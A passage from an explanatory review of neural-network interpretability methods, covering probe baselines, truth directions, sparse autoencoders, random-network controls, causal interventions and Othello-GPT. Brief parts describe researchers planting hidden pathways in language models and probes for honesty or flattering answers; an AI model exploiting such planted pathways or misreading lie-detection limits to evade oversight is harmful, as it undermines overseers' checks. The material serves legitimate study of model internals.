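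Although the share stayed stable, the network's average squared error rose under the shift from 1.03 to about 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator that knew τ². Some of that increase was unavoidable, since τ² had become harder to infer, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

Different raw scores can also correspond to similar shares of the headroom. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how deeply a laboratory sequenced each cell. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, and the ceiling was 0.97 on both. The probe therefore recovered 57% of the headroom between that baseline and the ceiling on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

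The result depends on which part of the input sets the floor, so Garg recommends choosing that part before looking at the probe's score. Both limits usually have to be estimated, and if either estimate is too low, U will be too high.

### Geography, truth and the user's demographics

Garg also re-analysed published probes of language models and of a network trained on the board game Othello. For the language models, the floor came from a predictor that saw only short sequences of letters or words in the text. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling, because locating a city takes knowledge that the probe's training data don't contain, and set it to 1. The shares are therefore approximate, because setting the ceiling to 1 makes U too low, and a better text-based predictor would raise the floor and lower U further.

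Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places, and the dates of people and events, from the hidden states of Llama-2 models. The table compares their results for the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models with Garg's floors, which are based only on the spelling of each name.

| Names | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
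| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some names include the location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Even so, the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom for places in the US and worldwide, so the models represent geography beyond what spelling reveals. For New York City, where names often include boroughs and numbers, the larger model's score was within the floor's margin of error and the smaller model's was below the floor. The probes therefore give no evidence that either model has a map of the city.

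Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent truth along a linear direction. In most of their datasets, a predictor given only the wording of the statements did little better than guessing. The exceptions were two datasets of statements comparing the size of two numbers, where its accuracy was 99% and 97%. It can reach this accuracy without comparing the numbers, because a statement that starts with a large number followed by "is larger than" is usually true.

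Transfer between datasets is a better test, since wording that helps on one seldom helps on another. When Garg trained the wording-based predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%. The published probes, trained and tested in the same way, scored 97%, or 94% of the headroom. They also scored 96% and 99% on negated translations after training on statements about cities and their negations, compared with a floor of 50%. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13-billion-weight model and 55% in the 70-billion-weight one. The 7% score means the probe had learned something that predicts truth in the first set and falsehood in the second.

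The evidence is weakest for demographics. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat. Their most accurate probes scored 98%, 94%, 96% and 97% respectively, while predictions from the text alone scored 98%, 92%, 97% and 96%. All four probe scores were within the margin of error of the text-only scores. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text contained many clues to them. Garg points out that these accuracies can't show whether the model represents its user. To find out, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

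### Truth directions after rewording and on new topics

A probe that detects truth itself should still work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models. Their probes transferred to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUC above chance (0.5) as a success.

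Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A variable for whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern, because it matches the truth of "Paris is in France" but is the opposite of the truth of "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence, which suggests that the model had combined the fact with the negation by then. Bao and colleagues probed only one layer of each model, so some of the differences they found between models may come from the choice of layer.

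Other changes in wording reduce probe performance more. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in AUC could not come from a probe's failure to transfer. On simple statements, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or more. It fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less probable to the model, and translation lowered it further than that trend would predict. Negation had no such effect on the nonlinear probe. The AUC fell about as fast for questions that the model normally answered correctly as for the full set.

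Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on familiar phrasing. The results for typos may have another explanation, because a badly garbled sentence contains less information about its original meaning. Garg's ceiling may therefore be lower for such sentences, and Haller and colleagues did not estimate it. This objection is weaker for unusual word order, because all the words are still present.

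A probe can perform little better than chance on reworded questions if researchers don't retrain it on the new wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" fitted to the original questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses a much easier test, in which the rewording only adds phrases such as "Simply put" before the answer. Its correctness probe had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

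How well a probe works on a new topic depends on how different that topic is from the one it was trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a supposed expert. In the other, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie.

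Further training for chat appears to be partly why probes fail on flattering answers. In a separate comparison, probes trained on other kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on such answers in the original 70-billion-weight model and 0.62 in its chat version.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, it worked on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that a probe trained on a single kind may miss the general ones. However, a joint probe can also succeed by adding up specialised directions. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones, and 0 for statements about arithmetic, while a second number does the same for arithmetic and is 0 for geography. Their sum separates true from false statements in both subjects, although the network has no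 common variable for truth.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found signs of this in a related problem, predicting whether a model's own answer is correct. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions and transferred poorly, though the pair trained on two general-knowledge datasets was an exception. Training on six datasets didn't produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Training on all seven gave about the same performance as adding the weights of the seven separate probes, as expected if the directions were specialised. The transfer between Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth is better evidence for a shared direction than their joint probe, because each probe in the transfer tests was trained on only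 one kind.

Truth directions also weaken when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was partly available, but along a different direction. The difference in statement length may have contributed to the first probe's low score.

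### Finding features without choosing them in advance

A probe can find only the variable that researchers decided to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction. They are small networks that turn a hidden state x into a long list of mostly zero features h and then rebuild x from it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

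with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation hᵢ. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and the feature is present in the hidden state with strength a. Its part of the loss is (a − hᵢ)² + λhᵢ, which is lowest at hᵢ = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the best hᵢ is 1.75 for a feature of strength 2 and zero for a feature of strength 0.2. This is one way an autoencoder can miss a variable that the network represents weakly but still needs.

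The autoencoder's features have no names, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. They often use a language model to automate this. The model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict which new passages will activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of the method, the autoencoder's features consistently scored higher than features found by splitting up the hidden states in other ways.

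A high interpretability score doesn't show that a network learned the features during training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia language models and of copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction errors. This is probably because a random network still responds differently to different words. A feature that is active whenever the word "Paris" appears is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about Paris. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with the same result from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

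### Plausible results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of important input features and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

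Its simplest example uses a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the hidden states correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. Among 1,000 independent tests, about 50 would pass that threshold by luck. A standard correction for multiple tests removes such findings. In harder cases, the correction doesn't help because a trained network scores well above chance but no higher than a randomly initialised one.

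The paper's remedy is to use random networks as the standard of comparison. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on B random ones. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. At least 20 random networks are needed for p to fall below that threshold, and 20 are enough only if none matches the trained network.

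The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A layer that doesn't beat the random copies can still carry the information, because even a random network passes on which words are in a sentence, and words such as "awful" or "the" reveal a lot about sentiment and grammar. Like Garg's floor, the test measures what the trained network adds to what a random network passes on.

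The third task was Gurnee and Tegmark's world geography, tested in Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. The random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for each token, and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. Most of the readable geography was therefore in the embeddings, which are also learned in training. Because the copies kept these embeddings, they test only what the later layers add. Testing whether the model had learned any geography at all would require a copy with random embeddings.

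A significant result shows that a probe can read the variable more easily from the trained network, but not that the network uses it. The paper also argues that several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements, a deeper problem that significance tests don't solve. For example, a probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities could be reading either whether the statement is true or whether the city and the country belong together. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer and which kinds of explanation they considered, report the uncertainty, and check whether the data fit only one explanation. If several fit, they should report all of them.

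## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can read a variable that the network doesn't use, as with the skin classifier whose output layer gave the lesion's width a weight of zero. A probe and the next layer can also read the same variable from different places. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both track whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the first perfectly and the second with occasional errors. A probe will rely on the first. If the next layer reads only the second, the probe will be right even on sentences where the network produces the wrong verb form, and changing the first number won't change the verb.

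Researchers test what the network uses mainly by erasing a direction in its hidden state, shifting the state along that direction, or replacing part of the state with the same part from another input.

### Erasing, shifting and swapping

To erase a variable, researchers remove the part of the hidden state h that lies along the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

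h − (w·h)w,

from which the probe gets the same reading for every input. If the network uses the direction, erasing it should change the output more than erasing a random one does.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this test to networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles by repeatedly refining an internal solution. Linear probes could read many properties of the puzzles, but erasing the probes' directions either affected performance weakly or affected it about as much as random controls did. The networks may still have used those properties, since erasing one direction leaves any copies stored in other directions.

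A probe and a network can also rely on some of the same features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's hidden states, taken before it answered "True" or "False", into features. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Removing features that both relied on flipped the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of random features.

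Shifting replaces h with h + λw, where λ sets the size of the shift. A large enough shift in almost any direction can disturb a network, so this test also needs a baseline for comparison. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) measures a noise floor, the typical effect of null interventions, and treats smaller effects as unresolved. It reports that a network's representations become readable before they causally affect its behavior.

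Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, corrected a model's mistakes by shifting its hidden state. Their prompts list pairs of words, add distracting text and then ask for one word's partner. The last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B answered 271 test prompts wrongly. They pushed the hidden state towards the answer that a probe had read from it, which corrected 174 of these mistakes. A random push of the same length corrected 21. Moving the state in the probe's direction can therefore control the answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

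An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's hidden state on one input with the same part from another input, and researchers can predict what the network should output if it uses that part. Suppose a network completes "(2 + 3) × 4 =" with 20 and "(1 + 6) × 5 =" with 35, and a probe reads the sum in brackets from one part of its hidden state. Researchers run both problems, copy that part from the second run into the first, and let the network finish. If the network uses the sum stored there, it should answer 7 × 4 = 28. If it doesn't use that part, perhaps because it works out 2 × 4 and 3 × 4 elsewhere and adds them, it should still answer 20. An answer of 35 would suggest that the part held the finished result.

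The second problem has to be chosen so that a stored sum and a stored result would lead to different outputs. "(1 + 6) × 4" would not work, because both would give 28. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

When researchers change a network's hidden states, the result depends on which layer they change and which output they observe. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) transplanted hidden states for a written rationale after each layer in turn and checked which claim the model made next. In one case, when the transplant came after the first layer, the claim matched the transplanted states 73.4% of the time and the actual text 25.0% of the time. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped hidden states while models were reasoning in writing. The swaps often changed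 which candidate answer a model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A probe that seemed to detect the model's decision may have detected only its next words. The researchers hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as negligible, so they don't conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the swap.

### Causal abstraction

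An interchange intervention tests one variable. Causal abstraction extends the idea to the claim that a network implements a whole algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i),

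where ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. The two must agree about what would happen under interventions as well as about ordinary runs.

One example is a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task checks the first pair, checks the second, and then compares the results. In a hand-built network, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when the first two inputs are the same. Together, these units correspond to the algorithm's first check.

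Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own coordinate. In the arithmetic example, let s be the sum and c the multiplier, and suppose the network stores them as h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c. The first problem, with s = 5 and c = 4, gives (9, 1), and the second, with s = 7 and c = 5, gives (12, 2). Copying only h₁ from the second problem into the first produces (12, 1), which represents a sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 5.5. The network would answer 35.75, which matches none of the predictions. Researchers therefore transform the hidden state so that s has its own coordinate, replace that coordinate with its value from the second problem, and transform back. This gives (11, 3), which represents a sum of 7 and a multiplier of 4, and the network answers 28.

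Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find such a transformation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts an invertible map until swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, this method revealed the algorithm by rotating the hidden layer, although no grouping of individual neurons had revealed it.

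### When any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
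- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

The reason is that the map can run the algorithm itself. Each hidden state identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and put each variable in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map's inverse only has to return a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. In the arithmetic example, the inverse could multiply 7 by 4 and return a state from which the network answers 28. Nonlinear probes have the same problem when they compute a variable instead of reading it from the hidden state.

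Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible nonlinear maps on networks with random weights. On the task with two pairs, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80%, against 50% for guessing. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm they tested for checks the order of the names and chooses the one that isn't the giver. The maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size tested. These models can't do the task, so alignment is possible even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

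The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that training will find it. One algorithm for the task with two pairs scored about 50% with every kind of map. In the language task, the maps also failed on test sentences with names that were not in their training data.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and reply that a claim that a network implements an algorithm always depends on which maps are permitted. Restricting the maps makes the claim informative again. A rotation can't multiply 7 by 4, so if the network outputs 28 after a swap in rotated coordinates, the network must have done the multiplication. Sutter and colleagues' own results fit this reply. In the largest Pythia model they tested, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, but linear maps did so only in the fully trained model.

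The reply depends on networks storing the relevant variables linearly. If a network stores one along a curve, researchers using a linear search may wrongly conclude that it is absent. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such a case in small recurrent networks, which stored a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector and its identity in the direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, but much of the research on these models is limited to linear encodings. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

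Geiger and colleagues argue for restricting the maps mainly on the grounds that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. An encoding that the network relies on should work for inputs that researchers haven't tried, while a contrived one probably won't. By that standard, the nonlinear maps' failure on new names is more direct evidence against them than their nonlinearity is. Testing a map on new kinds of input also doesn't require assuming how the network stores information.

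### Hidden states that the network never produces

Even a simple intervention, such as combining coordinates from two hidden states, can create a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a network's natural hidden states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exhaustive swapping of coordinates eventually produces states outside the natural set for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also measures shifts away from natural hidden states under three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding hidden states with sparse autoencoders, and distributed alignment search.

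A shift is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. In an example from the paper, a hidden state of four numbers feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of u₁, u₂ and u₃ is positive and class B otherwise. Class A inputs produce the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three. No natural input activates u₃.

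The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches to class A, as expected. But u₁ and u₂ are both zero, and the whole effect comes from the unit u₃, which plays no part in the network's normal decisions but now equals 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Such a change can also leave the output as expected in some contexts and produce a different error in others.

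Grant and colleagues reduced the gap between altered and natural states by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the same values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty narrowed the gap without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. However, the penalty shrinks both harmless and harmful shifts, and the researchers had no general way to distinguish them.

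In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether successful interventions worked through the right mechanism. Without an intervention, the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. After each successful intervention, the researchers switched the pathways off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

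Distance from natural hidden states was a poor way to identify successes that came through a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. These successes were closer to natural states than the genuine ones were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change flip the answer.

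Liu and Chen's alternative restricts each neuron in the later layers to the range it has on natural inputs with the same output. It then measures how much the difference between the two answers' logits shrinks, as a fraction of the typical difference on natural inputs. If the difference falls from 3 to 1 and the typical difference is 4, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. This test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, partly because the test is designed to remove such activity.

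The harder case is a pathway in which every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unnatural. In this case, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moved each layer's activity towards nearby natural examples raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in several settings, but it stayed close to chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

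Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially likely to find such pathways. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy may therefore be uninformative about the model's natural mechanism.

Experiments with planted pathways don't show how common such pathways are in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement did so when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. When tested on planted pathways, the threshold for heavy reliance caught 80% to 94% of cases that pushed neurons outside their natural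 ranges but at most 2.6% of cases that kept neurons within them, so the low figures in unmodified models don't rule out cases of the latter kind.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

An intervention may fail because the network really doesn't use the information, and sometimes it would answer better if it did. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the correct answer, H the final hidden state and Y the model's choice, the routing efficiency is

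η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H),

the used information divided by the available information. With four equally likely answers, a hidden state that identifies the right one contains 2 bits about it. A model that always chooses correctly has an efficiency of 1, and one that always gives the same answer has an efficiency of 0.

The researchers gave models a prompt that assigned a word to one key and then, after filler text, another word to a second key. After more filler, they asked for the first word. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often chose the wrong word. A linear probe on its final hidden state identified the right one in 74% of those cases, compared with 2% for guessing. With 1,024 tokens, the model answered none of 400 prompts correctly, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the assignments every 128 tokens.

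Karim and colleagues argue that if a probe's reading carries more information about the answer than the model's choice does, the model is provably failing to use available information. This is true of the choice itself, but it doesn't show where the information was lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the hidden state equal Z, and let the logits for the two answers be

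(0, Z − 2).

The logits are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The model always chooses 0, so its routing efficiency is zero, and a probe is right whenever the model is wrong. The second logit still reveals Z exactly, and that information is lost only when the model picks the larger logit. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would make every answer correct, which is a simple example of the kind of repair that last-layer retraining can make.

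In most language models, the complete list of logits has far more entries than the final hidden state has dimensions, so it normally determines that state. The logits of a few candidate answers can still leave out information. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for this by training one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of 25 candidates. On 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, with no detectable difference in loss. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. On errors from an early checkpoint, the logit decoder had a much lower loss. The logits can't contain more information than the state that produced them, so that gap must reflect the limits of the decoders.

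The last step of the network also takes time to learn. It turns the final hidden state into logits using the readout, a table with one list of numbers per token. The model chooses between "are" and "is" by comparing their logits, which amounts to reading the hidden state along one fixed direction, but a probe can find a better direction.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tracked Pythia models through pretraining. By step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural. The model still chose the verb at chance, even with the best readout the researchers borrowed from other intermediate checkpoints.

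On ordinary text, combining Pythia-1B's hidden states from training step 256 with its readout from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats. The early readout was therefore not yet making full use of the information in the hidden states, and an evaluation based only on outputs would have underestimated what those states encoded.

He and colleagues tested whether the readout's speed of learning affects this delay by training models with 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The faster the readout learned, the smaller the early gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed. The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They ran each setting only once. The readout also made up about 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may differ in larger models.

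## Sequence models tested against a known world: Othello and planetary orbits

A short program can compute the exact state of a board game or a simulated planetary system at every step, so researchers can compare the whole state with a network's hidden states and predictions. With ordinary text, they can check only fragments of what a language model represents, because they can't write down the true state of the world behind each word.

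### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Each token named one of the 60 squares that start empty. The tokens didn't reveal who had moved, what colour any disc was, or that the squares formed a grid. The main training set had 20 million games, with every move chosen at random from the legal ones. The loss was therefore lowest for a network that gave all legal moves the same probability and illegal moves none. To find the legal moves, a network needs the discs' current colours, which can change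 many times during a game.

On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. A network trained on about 112,000 championship games did worse, making illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

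Other architectures can learn the game too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and all had error rates below 0.1% with the full set of random games. With 2 million games, the error rates were still between 8% and 17%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than copies that started from random weights. Even with the full data, all the models had error rates between 3% and 6% when producing two moves at a time, whereas the error rates for two independent single moves would add up to less than 0.2%.

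### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares at every layer, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board in a nonlinear form.

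In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of for its colour. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white.

To see why the labels matter so much, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when m = cp is +1. If the hidden state stores m and p, the colour is

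c = mp.

This is the XOR problem again, which linear probes can't solve. The original nonlinear probes had probably computed part of the answer themselves. The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the task better, because the same rule decides which moves are legal for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, makes this argument and reports that linear probes work even on a single-layer version of the network.

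A probe could still score well even if the network had not tracked any changes of colour, because many discs keep the colour they started with. Garg therefore calculated a floor using a predictor based on who had placed each disc and how long ago, but not on which discs had changed colour. The ceiling is 1, since the moves determine the board. The table shows accuracies and, in the last two columns, the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that each probe recovered.

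| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Share, linear | Share, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe scored below the floor, so it gives no evidence that the network represents changes of colour. With the other labels, a linear probe recovered 92% of the headroom, which is strong evidence that the network does represent them. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original studies used, which may be why the nonlinear black/white probe did worse here than in 2022. Its 2022 accuracy of about 98% would recover roughly 90% of the headroom if measured against the same floor.

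### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed the hidden state h until the probe read a different colour for one square. They used gradient descent, as in training, but adjusted the hidden state instead of the weights:

h ← h − α·∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's loss for the edited board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at several layers, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

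If the edited board has N legal moves, those should be the network's N most probable moves. The researchers counted each illegal move in the network's top N, and each legal move missing from it, as an error, so one wrong move counts as two errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

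Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden state, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc from the board and left 0.02 errors.

Edits of this kind can succeed through pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and a board that no game can reach probably requires an unnatural hidden state. But an accidental pathway would be unlikely to produce the whole list of legal moves specified by the rules of Othello for thousands of edited boards.

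The network doesn't rely only on its internal board to predict legal moves, though. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network first got the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer. Few squares are empty by then and more of those are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to combine the board with a simpler rule.

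### From the board to the rules

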